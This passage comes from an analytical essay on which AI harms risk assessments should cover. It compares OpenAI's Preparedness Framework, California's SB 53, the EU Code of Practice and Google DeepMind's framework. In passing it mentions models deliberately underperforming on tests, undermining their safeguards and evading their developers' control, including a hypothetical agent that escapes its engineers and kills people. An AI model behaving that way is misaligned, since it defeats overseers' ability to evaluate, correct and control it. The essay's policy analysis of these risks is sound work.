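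Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave structural risks out of their list, and mention people's gradual loss of skills as one example. Checking the list against incidents could not have shown whether that omission matters, because the loss of a skill, such as the ability to write a clear argument, doesn't happen in a single incident. Even if the loss eventually contributed to a disaster, an incident database would probably record the disaster under another cause, such as an engineer's mistake or a minister's bad decision.

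Incident counts are also a poor guide to how common a direct harm is. If reports of fraud double in a year, fraud may have doubled, or journalists may have become more interested in it. To turn the count into a rate, an analyst would need to know how many people used the systems and what share of victims came forward, which some victims of blackmail have good reasons not to do.

When an effect produces no distinct events, researchers have to measure the same thing repeatedly and look for a change in its level. Payroll records make this possible for jobs, and school examinations could do the same for writing. The measurements have to start early enough to provide a baseline. The ADP records are useful largely because they go back to before November 2022, and the longer series, which goes back to 2018, let the team separate the pandemic boom from the later decline. If nobody tests how well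 junior doctors diagnose patients without AI until all of them have trained with it, there will be no earlier level for comparison. A baseline is worth far more than the effort of collecting it, and collection can start before anyone agrees on whether there is a problem.

### Changes that nobody can observe in advance

Repeated measurement doesn't help when an outcome is so rare that the count is always zero. Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Suppose the chance of such a war is 0.2% a year, and AI doubles it to 0.4% by exposing hidden submarines. The chance of getting through the next ten years without a nuclear war then falls from 98.0% to 96.1%. Because that outcome is almost equally likely in both cases, an analyst who observed it would learn almost nothing about whether AI had doubled the risk.

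Analysts can still study the steps that come before a war, though the last step, from a crisis to a war, is the only one with no record to learn from. In the submarine example, navies can test how well a rival could find the submarines, but they will keep the answers secret. If the owner prepares to launch sooner, there may be visible signs, such as a change in how many submarines put to sea.

An analyst can use a model of the situation to work out which of these signs matter. If the country needs two of its ten submarines to survive for its threat of retaliation to be believable, a rival that improves from finding one to finding five has changed very little, but going from eight to nine removes the deterrent. Even with this crude model, an analyst would know to watch for that step, which would not stand out in the average yearly improvement. However, the need for two surviving submarines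 is an assumption that the analyst can't confirm from the model.

Analysts have to rely on expert judgement for questions that measurement and theory leave open, and it works better on small questions than on large ones. Experts can give almost any number for how much AI raises the risk of nuclear war, and nobody will be able to tell who was right. It may be possible to check later how well they estimated the chance that a navy will be able to follow a particular type of submarine by 2030. Experts who do badly on checkable questions deserve less weight on the others, although doing well on questions about submarines doesn't prove that someone understands how presidents behave in a crisis.

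Splitting the question into steps also shows where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose experts disagree by a factor of three about each of the three steps. The product of the high estimates would then be 27 times the product of the low ones. If a navy's tests settled the first step, the range would shrink only to a factor of nine. More tests could not narrow it much further, because the remaining disagreement is about what governments would do.

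## The tests for deciding what to include

The most explicit published test of which risks a developer should track makes measurement a condition. It comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI tracks a capability closely, which means testing for it before major releases and preparing safeguards, only if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria:

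- The risk is plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway from advanced AI to a severe harm.
- It is measurable, meaning that tests of what a model can do closely track the potential for the harm.
- It is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- It is net new. The same people could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale and cost, with older tools such as those of 2021.
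- It is "instantaneous or irremediable". Once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it.

OpenAI still used this framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the highest cybersecurity level. The criteria may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

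### Four cases under the five criteria

OpenAI's framework covers only one of the four cases in the table, help with biological weapons. The entries for the other three come from applying the wording of its criteria.

| Criterion | Help with bioweapons | Weakened nuclear deterrence | Mass unemployment | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes, in part | Hardly, because the data are secret | Hardly, because employers decide | No |
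| Severe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it costs lives or money |
| Net new | Yes, for beginners | Yes, if older tools could not find the weapons | Depends on the description | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes, if the outcome is a war | Depends on the reading | Yes, if it is permanent |

The bioweapons case fits the criteria because OpenAI wrote them with such cases in mind. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of an attack, from the idea to the release, and a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a beginner with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Experts could already make some of these weapons in 2021, but the risk still counts as new because the criterion is whether the same people could have made them then.

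AI's effect on nuclear deterrence fails the tests mainly because a developer cannot measure it. A developer can test how well a model analyzes sensor data, but only a navy knows whether the model would find real submarines. OpenAI's entry for nuclear risks covers helping someone build a weapon, and OpenAI says it cannot fully study even that without access to classified information.

Mass unemployment is easily severe enough. If five million people each lose $60,000 a year in wages, they lose $300 billion a year in total, although part of that money goes to customers and shareholders. Whether the outcome is new depends on the description. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, but it would be new for employers to permanently have no use for a quarter of workers. Measurement is the larger obstacle here too. A test can show that a model does an accountant's tasks well,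 but the number of accountants who lose their jobs depends on employers, customers and the law.

The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe does surprisingly well on these tests. They set out a causal pathway for it, it is unprecedented, and it is irremediable if they are right that people could not reverse it. It fails the test of measurability and may also fail the test of severity, because OpenAI defines severity by deaths, injuries and financial damage. People who lived long and comfortable lives without any say in their future would not count as severely harmed under this definition.

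The last criterion, "instantaneous", excludes less than its name suggests, because its definition concerns only how soon people feel the harm once the outcome has occurred. Unemployment might take ten years to reach 25%, and the people without jobs would still feel it at once. OpenAI probably means to exclude slow harms too, since *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the criteria as a way to choose which risks to prepare for in advance. People can respond to a slow, repairable harm when they see it, which is a good reason to give slow harms lower priority, provided that somebody is watching for them.

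Measurability therefore accounts for most of the exclusions. A risk must meet all five criteria, so even a very severe one is excluded if nobody can test for it. This is defensible for OpenAI's purpose, which is to set thresholds that trigger safeguards, because the company cannot know that a model has crossed a threshold if nobody can measure it. But a risk analysis can also inform other decisions, such as whether to delay a release, for which a large harm with a very uncertain probability may matter more than a small, measurable one.

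OpenAI partly allows for this with a second list, called Research Categories, of capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The list includes a model's ability to deliberately underperform in tests and to undermine its safeguards. Nothing on the list concerns jobs, public institutions or relations between states. OpenAI adds that its other safety work covers many less severe harms, so leaving a risk out of the framework, as it did with persuasion in 2025, does not imply that the risk is unimportant.

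### Indirect effects that OpenAI already tracks

The criteria do not require a harm to be direct, and two of the three areas that OpenAI tracks depend on indirect effects. AI self-improvement is the clearest example. Faster AI research does not itself hurt anyone, but OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities and new risks could appear too quickly for its current oversight methods to find and reduce them, and that people might lose control of the AI system.

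OpenAI also measures this. A model reaches the "High" level if, relative to 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be OpenAI making a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in 4 weeks instead of 20, and keeping up that pace for several months. These thresholds describe a company's pace of work, which depends on its staff and computers as well as on the model.

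A company that measures its own research this way should be able to set comparable thresholds for other workplaces. A developer could ask its customers how many hours a model saves on invoices or legal contracts, and decide beforehand what result would make it warn the government. The figures would be rougher than those from its own offices and would not measure job losses, but the pace of research does not measure how many people a faster research programme will harm either. OpenAI says the acceleration could have "hard-to-predict" consequences, which does not fit well with a criterion that requires an identifiable causal pathway.

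In cybersecurity, the harm at the "High" level also results from a structural change. OpenAI says that a model that removes the bottlenecks in hacking could upset the balance between attack and defence, because criminals could automate their existing attacks and carry out many more of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used almost the same mechanism in 2019 to explain why the structural perspective was necessary.

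Some of OpenAI's planned responses also reach beyond its models. It lists contributing to better policies and tools for defenders in cybersecurity, and working on pandemic preparedness for the most dangerous biological capabilities. A company can therefore include an effect that passes through the rest of society and do something useful about it. OpenAI would need a reason other than indirectness to leave out effects on nuclear deterrence or jobs.

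### The counterfactual test

The "net new" criterion is one version of a counterfactual test, which includes an effect only if it would not have happened anyway. The test is reasonable as long as "anyway" has a clear meaning. When several companies release similar models, every company's analysis can leave out the same harm, because another company's model would have caused it anyway.

Suppose three companies release equally capable models on the same day. Criminals were doing $10 million of damage a year before the releases, and they now do $40 million, which is what they would do with any one of the models. Each company asks what would have happened without its own model, finds that criminals would have used one of the others, and correctly reports that its release added no damage, even though the three releases together added $30 million a year.

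Derek Parfit discussed this kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, so each can say that he would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he defined the group that causes the harm as the smallest one that could have prevented it if all its members had acted differently. In the earlier example, that group is the three companies, and it does not include a fourth company whose model is too weak to help criminals.

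Another of Parfit's examples applies to companies that each make a small difference. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Once all the torturers have pressed their buttons, the victims are in agony. If each torturer assessed only his own button, he would report no perceptible harm.

Parfit was asking which acts are wrong, whereas a risk analysis predicts what will happen. A company might fairly reply that if it withdraws its model alone, criminals will still do $40 million of damage. Zero is the right figure for deciding on its own release when its rivals' releases are already settled, but $30 million is the right figure for deciding whether to support a rule that binds all three companies. An analyst needs to report both figures to inform both decisions.

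Even the estimate of zero depends on what the company assumes about its rivals. If one company releases its model in January and the others follow in July, as already planned, the early release adds six months of damage, or $15 million in the first year. If the others release theirs only because the first company did, its release adds the whole $30 million. A developer that compares its model with its rivals' models should therefore say whether and when the rivals would release theirs if it held back its own.

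An analyst can divide responsibility for last year's damage using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the damage each company would add over every order in which the companies could have released their models. Three companies can release in six orders, and each company comes first in two of them. The first release adds $30 million in damage and the later ones add nothing, so each company's share is 2/6 × $30 million, or $10 million. Unlike the three zeros, these shares add up to the total. But like an attributional assessment, they do not show how much damage one company could prevent by acting alone.

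OpenAI avoids part of the problem by fixing its baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, it compares the help a model gives with the help available from unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. The baseline excludes rivals' later models, so they cannot make a new OpenAI model look harmless.

The fixed date has a drawback. By 2030, anyone might be able to download a model that helps a terrorist as much as OpenAI's newest one does. The newest model would still be dangerous compared with 2021, but blocking its answers about viruses would frustrate biologists without stopping a terrorist who had the downloadable one. The comparison with 2021 would correctly show how much the danger had grown, but not that restricting one more model was the way to reduce it. A government might do better to make companies check who orders synthetic DNA.

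When OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, however, it uses a baseline that changes with the risk other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

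These conditions should prevent a race in which each company keeps undercutting the last, because a company that stays more protective than its least careful rival gives that rival no new reason to weaken its safeguards. But they allow all the other companies to weaken theirs to nearly the rival's level. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. Overall risk might barely change, since criminals could already use the rival's model. Other companies with the same policy could then do likewise. If a regulator later forced the rival to block 99%, criminals could use several other models instead. A company applying these conditions should therefore also ask how much risk its change would add if the rival improved.

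### The control test

Another test is to include the effects that the analyst's organisation can change. This resembles Justice Sotomayor's view that an agency has to study an effect only if it could act on what it learns. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a database of AI risks in India, gives a version of the test that people without technical training can use. A risk is a "safety risk" if deploying a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it.

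The rule gives sensible results in many cases. If a lending system turns down applicants from certain castes because of skewed training data, its developers can train a new version on better data, so the risk is a safety risk. A flood that destroys the computers the system runs on is not a safety risk, because a new version would not help. Aggarwal and colleagues also count the case in which someone uses AI to make a malicious fake video, because better safeguards in the model could have prevented it. Under the rule, developers cannot ignore a harm merely because a user chose to cause it, and engineers can use the rule to pick out the risks on a long list that they can work on.

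Aggarwal and colleagues place labour market disruption, digital addiction and the decline of people's thinking skills in a separate category because technical changes alone cannot solve them. This standard is stricter than the paper's rule, which requires only that a new version could mitigate the risk. A chatbot that flattered its users less and ended conversations sooner would probably reduce addiction, so addiction meets the rule. Fake videos should fail the stricter standard, since a person refused by one model can use another. The paper applies the looser standard to fake videos and the stricter one to addiction.

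Taken literally, the looser standard excludes almost nothing, because developers can conceivably mitigate nearly any harm from a model by releasing a new version that does very little. It is more useful to ask how much a realistic new version would reduce the harm and what users would lose. A new version of the biased lending system might remove most of the bias with little loss to users. For job losses, a version that did only half of each task would save some jobs by being a worse product, and customers would go elsewhere.

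When anyone can download a model, the result of the test can also depend on when the developer applies it. Before release, the developer can add safeguards. After release, a safer version does not remove the copies people already have, so the same misuse might no longer count as something a new version could mitigate. A developer that applied the test only after release could give up control of a model and then leave the consequences out of its analysis because it no longer controlled them.

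A company can also do more than change its model. It can delay a release, charge more, choose its customers or warn a government. Changing the flaw-finding model would do little to calm a rival state that fears it, but giving that state time to repair its networks might help. A control test limited to changes in the model leaves out these options.

Whether a developer controls something is also a poor test of whether to include it in the analysis, because a developer can act on facts it cannot change. For example, if hospitals are slow to install software fixes, the developer has a reason to delay releasing a model that finds software flaws.

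Some harms, such as the translator's falling fees, can end up on nobody's list even when everyone applies the control test honestly. The developer cannot restore her income with a new version, her customers are only choosing the cheaper service, and a competition authority would find nothing illegal. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge how much their boundary can exclude when they call the societal risks they set aside "some of the most existential threats posed by AI".

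### The case for a narrow boundary

Supporters of a narrow boundary do not have to believe that structural effects are small. Their argument can rest on these premises:

1. Attention is limited, so every additional pathway takes time from the others.
2. The evidence is clearer for harms that a particular model does or helps someone do, so time spent on them produces more reliable conclusions.
3. An analysis reduces risk only if someone is accountable for acting on it, and for these harms that is clearly the developer.

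One could argue that a developer should study a few severe dangers from its own models and leave wider changes in society to others. OpenAI gives a reason that could support this view when it explains that it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks would get enough attention.

An obvious objection is that a company could hire more people and cover more pathways without neglecting the ones it already studies. A virologist who tests a model's knowledge of pathogens loses no time if the company also hires a labour economist. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted AI policy to bring in social scientists and historians, many of whom study how outcomes such as segregation and war can come about without anyone intending them.

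A weaker form of the premise is still true, because companies can hire more analysts more easily than they can give decision-makers more time. At OpenAI, one group of senior staff reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership. If such a group has 20 hours before a release, it can spend nearly seven hours on each of three dangers, or 40 minutes on each of thirty. That is a good reason to keep the final list short, but not to shorten the search, because someone has to examine many pathways to find the three that deserve seven hours.

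The payroll records gave a more precise estimate of a change in the job market than the laboratory trial gave of AI's help to beginners, which weakens the premise about evidence. Defenders of a narrow boundary could still point to cases such as nuclear deterrence, where there is no record of the last step. A stronger objection than imprecision in those cases is that a very uncertain estimate is easy to skew. A company that wants to release a model can always argue that a less careful rival will otherwise take the lead, and nobody can check the claim. It has less room to invent a justification if it has promised to pass a particular biology test.

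That weakness of uncertain estimates should count for more than the claim that direct harms are easier to measure. It supports strict rules for using uncertain pathways, such as letting a company cite them as a reason for more caution but not for less. But it does not support leaving them out, because the possibility that a rival will take the lead is itself a structural consideration, and companies will think about it whether or not they include it in their published analysis.

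A company can be accountable for its analysis of a structural effect without being accountable for the whole harm. A regulator can ask a developer why its model helped a criminal, but it cannot sensibly ask one developer why employment fell across a whole country. Almost any company could also claim to have "considered society", which is harder for an outside auditor to check than whether the company carried out a biology test. But the auditor could check whether the company listed the pathways it left out, explained why, and published the ranges it had assumed for them. This documentation would take a few pages.

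### The case for a wide boundary

The opposite argument starts from what decisions are for:

1. Whether a decision is a good one depends on all its effects, including those that pass through other people.
2. The omitted pathways may be the largest.
3. A remedy designed for one pathway can move the risk to another.

An analysis that leaves out a large enough indirect effect can recommend the wrong decision even when every figure in it is right. For example, early studies of corn ethanol left out the effect of clearing land, which was enough to cancel the fuel's apparent benefit.

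Someone could accept that total effects matter and still deny that each organisation should calculate them. Surgeons treat whoever needs treatment without asking whether the patient will go on to commit a crime, and they leave crime to the police. Medicine probably does more good this way. Similarly, developers might do more good by making their own models safe than by trying to predict the future of work, something they have no special expertise in.

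The comparison with surgeons works only if somebody else does the work surgeons leave out. Police forces do that work and don't depend on surgeons for information, but many effects of AI have no equivalent body to study them. Before a release, the developer may also be the only one that knows what its model can do. The objection is therefore strongest against a developer that tries to do everything itself, and weakest when nobody else would study an effect the developer leaves out.

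An analysis should include a pathway only if its steps can be stated and its plausible range of effects could change the decision. Omitted pathways may be the largest, but that alone is weak grounds for including any particular one, because anyone can imagine an enormous unknown effect. A company that took every such possibility seriously could never release anything or justify withholding anything. Governments acting out of fear and the loss of human influence both meet the test, since their steps have been stated and their ranges are wide enough to affect the decision.

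When a company blocks misuse of its model, some of the risk probably moves to other models. If it blocks 100 criminals, 80 of them might try a rival's model, and 60 of those might get the help they want. The company would have recorded 100 criminals blocked but stopped only 40 from getting help.

Research on ordinary crime suggests that displacement is common but far from complete. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and street lighting. They found signs that crime had moved elsewhere in 26% of comparisons. In 27%, crime also fell in untreated areas nearby. Displacement could be more common with AI, because switching chatbots takes less effort than moving to another neighbourhood. The crime findings are still evidence against assuming that a narrow fix merely moves the problem.

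A safeguard can also replace one kind of harm with another. The company with the flaw-finding model could sell it only to twenty large banks and software firms. Fewer criminals would get it, but small hospitals would not have it either, and the twenty firms would gain an advantage over everyone else. An analysis of misuse alone would show a clear improvement. This is the most persuasive part of the case for a wide boundary, because the developer's own remedy causes these effects and they are fairly predictable. Even a developer that refuses to study society in general can reasonably examine how its safeguards affect the people who lose access.

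### Counting structural benefits

It seems fair for an analysis that includes the structural harms of AI to include the structural benefits too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said briefly in 2019 that their perspective also offered a new way to think about benefits, and asked others to explore it. Leaving benefits out can change a decision. In the earlier example, the flaw-finding model's expected harm of 70 units exceeded the company's limit of 60. But the model might also help governments repair their networks, which would make intrusions fail more often and lower the risk of conflict. If that removed 30 units of expected harm, the total would be 40 and the company could release the model.

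The same structure can have both good and bad effects. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described competition as driving progress, giving people choice and helping prevent a concentration of power. But Krueger expects competition to make companies reckless. An analyst who includes the race between developers as a harm must also include the danger of having only one developer.

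The objection is therefore correct about which pathways to examine, but this does not mean that any benefit can cancel any harm. Better-defended networks reduce the probability of conflict, so they belong in the estimate of that risk. Cheaper translation does not make war less likely, so it should be reported separately for whoever has to weigh the benefit against the risk. If an analyst subtracted it from the risk of war, a model could meet a safety limit by being profitable enough.

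Adding up gains and losses also hides who gets them. If 1,000 translators each lose $20,000 a year and a million customers each save $25, the country gains a net $5 million. The customers will hardly notice, while some translators may lose half their income. A government might still welcome the change and use part of the gain to help the translators, but it can do that only if the analysis reports the gains and losses separately.

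Defenders of a risks-only analysis also reply that companies already describe the benefits of their products at length, so a document about dangers restores some balance. This is reasonable if decision-makers read both kinds of document and both kinds meet the same standard of evidence.

The line between harms and lost benefits also depends on the baseline. Aggarwal and colleagues want Indian developers to treat a failure to achieve public aims as a risk. Their example is a farming tool that helps large farms but not small ones, because small farmers have poor internet connections. The small farmers may have lost nothing compared with having no tool, but they have lost something compared with having a tool that worked for everyone. Anyone who uses the second baseline also has to count the harm from delay, such as patients going without a useful diagnostic system during an extra year of testing.

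A deeper form of the symmetry objection is that the distant effects of AI are so uncertain that we can treat the good and bad ones as cancelling out. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, we have no reason to expect the unknown effects to be good rather than bad. A delayed train changes who meets whom, and therefore which children are born, but the train company can ignore this because it has no such reason. In the second, we have specific reasons on both sides but cannot tell how strong they are. AI's effect on nuclear deterrence is of this second kind, since AI might expose submarines but might also help inspectors check a treaty. An analyst cannot ignore both effects, because nothing guarantees that they are the same size. More research might show which is larger, though no research could settle the question for the delayed train.

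### Different boundaries for different bodies

The natural compromise is for developers to study what their models do and help people do, while governments and researchers study the wider effects. This keeps the attention and accountability of a narrow boundary and could in principle cover everything a wide one would. The four cases show how well it might work.

| Case | Who could analyze it | What they would need from developers |
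|---|---|---|
| Help with bioweapons | Developers, with government biologists | Access to models before release |
| Weakened nuclear deterrence | Defence ministries | Early notice of advances in data analysis |
| Mass unemployment | Labour ministries and statistics offices | Data on the tasks that customers hand over to AI |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No obvious body | Data on the decisions that firms and governments hand over |

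Suitable bodies exist for the first three cases, but naming one is not enough if it has not accepted the job or lacks the staff to do it. The defence ministry has a further problem because it serves one side. It may study how AI could expose its own submarines but welcome the discovery that AI exposes a rival's, even though that discovery also makes war more likely.

Information also has to arrive in time. A labour ministry that learns about a model from employment statistics will be months or years too late to affect the release. Developers could share their test results and usage data earlier, but they have commercial reasons not to. A ministry that depends on voluntary disclosure will see only what the companies choose to show it.

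Separate analyses can also each find an acceptable level of harm when the total is unacceptable. If a developer finds 40 units of expected harm from misuse, a ministry finds 50 from structural effects, and each tolerates up to 60, neither will object, even though the total is 90. Someone has to add the figures and compare the sum with a single limit, or divide the limit in advance, for example by allowing each body 30 units. Either way, both bodies have to measure harm in the same units, which is difficult when one counts deaths and the other counts lost jobs.

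Adding up the effects is not enough when they interact, as they did when the hospital installed an AI system and dismissed the second doctor. A ministry might find that unemployed citizens can still protect themselves by voting and protesting, while a police authority finds that better surveillance is harmless in a country where the government needs its workers. Both could be right under the conditions they assumed, but mass unemployment and surveillance are dangerous together, so at least one body has to examine the combinations.

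The results must also be able to change what developers do. If a labour ministry concludes that a release would cause great harm but can only publish a report, the decision still rests on the developer's narrower analysis. A ministry could instead use measures such as wage insurance or taxes, which will often suit job losses better than banning a model. No response after a conflict between nuclear powers would be good enough, so the body that studies that risk needs some influence before the release.

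Gradual loss of influence is the hardest case for the compromise because it happens through many decisions in many places. A health ministry might see that AI now allocates hospital beds, and the courts might see that it drafts judgments, and each may reasonably approve of the change it sees. OpenAI now presents human control over the future as a central concern, and its November 2026 statement proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. It also supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But a limit on capability would not by itself show how many decisions people had already handed over to weaker systems. A parliament could ask its national audit office to count these decisions every year, starting with those that officials can no longer reverse.

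## What AI laws, company frameworks and audits include

California and the European Union both require developers of the most capable AI models to assess severe risks. California's law covers only sudden disasters above a certain size. The EU's rules can also cover slower harms, such as a loss of economic security, but only if the harm comes from abilities that the most advanced models have. The frameworks that companies have written to meet these rules mostly cover only the few dangers listed in the rules.

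### California's SB 53

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. To count as catastrophic, a risk has to meet all of these conditions:

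- The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
- That harm would arise from a single incident.
- In the incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

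The definition covers indirect harm. A terrorist who gets help from a model still has to decide to release the virus, but the risk is included because the model would have materially contributed to the deaths.

The condition about human oversight may exclude even a deadly cyberattack if a person supervises the model. Suppose the criminal in the hospital case directs the flaw-finding model step by step. The model is then arguably under human supervision, which would put the break-in outside the definition no matter how many patients die. If he types one instruction and leaves the model to work unattended, the break-in may fall within the definition. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* omits this condition when it lists cyberattacks among the law's dangerous capabilities.

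The words "single incident" exclude any harm that reaches the threshold only when someone adds up separate events. If the flaw-finding model helps 500 criminal groups and each does $3 million of damage, the total is $1.5 billion, but no incident comes near $1 billion. Deaths work the same way. If one attack shuts down 40 hospitals overnight and two patients die in each, the 80 deaths probably belong to one incident. If 40 gangs each attack one hospital over the course of a year, the same number of deaths belongs to 40 incidents. (The law's list of definitions has no entry for "incident", so a court may have to decide the cases in between.)

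Mass unemployment does not meet the single-incident condition because it builds up through millions of separate hiring decisions, and future wages may not count as property anyway. The gradual loss of human influence does not meet it either. However, a single incident can have slow causes. For example, engineers might spend three years getting used to approving whatever an AI agent proposes, until the agent evades their control one night and 60 people die. The law would cover this because the deaths arise from one incident, even though its causes built up over years.

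The law also excludes weakened nuclear deterrence, for a different reason. A nuclear war would easily be large and sudden enough, but a model that had only helped a navy find submarines would not have done anything on the law's list. The same is true of the rushed repair that shuts down a hospital, even if it kills hundreds, because frightened engineers made the repair. Deleting the word "single" would therefore bring in the 500 criminal groups, at least where the model acted on its own, but not the repair or the war.

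MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft of California's law with broader wording. The draft covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", with a threshold of 100 people. The final law lowered the threshold to 50 but dropped schemes and courses of conduct. Under the draft, one gang that used a model to defraud thousands of people might have counted as a single scheme, but fraud by five hundred unrelated gangs probably still would not have been covered.

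A practical argument for the narrower wording is that an incident has a date, victims and often a log, so a developer can report it and an official can investigate. SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and nobody could report a decline in hiring on that schedule. The reporting rule is wider than the definition of catastrophic risk in one respect, because it covers a loss of control that kills or injures even one person. The developer of the flaw-finding model would probably have to report the patient's death if the model broke into the hospital by itself, but probably not if a criminal used the model to break in.

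From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals of these reports every year, which might reveal a build-up of small losses of control, but not of small frauds. California's Department of Technology will also review each year whether the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers are out of date, but this review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 sets a good baseline for measuring added risk. It excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but only if they can find it somewhere other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A company therefore can't report that its model adds no risk just because other companies' models are equally dangerous.

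The law also gives companies a reason to promise little. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes and may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, so each commitment it adds is another it could break.

New York's own law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When California's law was still a bill, MultiState noted that it and the RAISE Act had similar requirements to report critical safety incidents.

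### The EU's four named risks and its longer list

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, as the Act defines them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice from July 2025, sets out one way to do this. The experts who led the drafting call the Code voluntary because companies can decline to sign it, but the Act's obligations are binding.

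Companies that sign must treat four risks as systemic, whatever their own analysis finds: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they write scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and set measurable capability tiers.

The Code also requires companies to list other possible risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on the examples in an appendix, which include economic security, democratic processes, public mental health, the environment and the concentration of power. They then examine each possible risk's nature and sources and decide which risks are systemic. One possible source is the balance between attack and defence, so identifying risks includes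 looking at structural causes.

A risk that the company finds this way gets the same kind of analysis as the four named ones, except that the company can use other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable if capability tiers don't suit it. The Code allows the analysis to include a risk that nobody can test for, whereas OpenAI's five criteria exclude it.

The list of risks narrows most when the company decides which ones are systemic. The Act's definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which can exclude harms that take time to develop. Suppose that in 2026 only the best models can do all of an accountant's work, and that most accountants lose their jobs in 2029, after cheap models have learned to do the same. An assessment in 2026 could omit this harm because few accountants have lost their jobs yet, and one in 2029 could omit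 it because the capability is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

The Code partly addresses this in a recital, under which companies should extrapolate from current adoption rates when they identify risks. An analyst who did this in 2026 would ask what happens once the capability becomes cheap, and could then include the accountants. But the company makes that judgement first, and it has little to gain from adding a fifth risk to the four it must cover.

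Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the Code's first draft, warned that effort spent on the draft's categories would leave too few resources for systemic risks with better recent evidence. It also objected to handling such risks at the level of the model, without regard to context. The duty to search for other risks partly answers that criticism, but a company has to analyse unemployment only if it first concludes that unemployment qualifies as a systemic risk, whereas it must always analyse the four named risks.

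### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California's law and the EU's. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The document uses "systemic" for both catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the EU's. Using one term is convenient for compliance but hides a difference, because only California's law requires the harm to come from a single incident.

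OpenAI's summary of the threshold is also less precise than the law. Its example is more than 50 fatalities, while SB 53 counts serious injuries too. An explosion that killed 20 people and badly injured 40 would meet California's threshold but not match OpenAI's example. OpenAI's definition may still cover such an explosion, because the company presents the figure as one case that the definition includes.

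The document addresses the same four categories of risk as the EU. OpenAI says it has structured processes for identifying systemic risks, but it does not mention economic security or the concentration of power, or explain why they were dropped. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU, so a fuller explanation may exist elsewhere.

California's legal threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm, but the harm must come from a single incident, which OpenAI's framework does not require. If AI helped thieves take $200,000 from each of a million companies, the $200 billion total would be severe under OpenAI's definition, though the risk would still have to meet the framework's other four criteria. The law would exclude these losses because no single theft would come close to its threshold.

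Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers misuse of its models for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, along with the dangers of misaligned models and of AI that speeds up AI research. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need for each. Those capabilities become the thresholds for action. This method works well when the harm depends on one ability, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, but badly for unemployment, because no particular ability marks the point at which employers stop hiring.

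Google DeepMind's framework mentions "structural risks" only as something that faster AI research could make worse. The company is concerned that such acceleration could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks, so it sets a threshold for models that have substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. Like OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement, this one relies partly on the company's own records of its research. The framework has no similar threshold for effects on jobs or relations between states.

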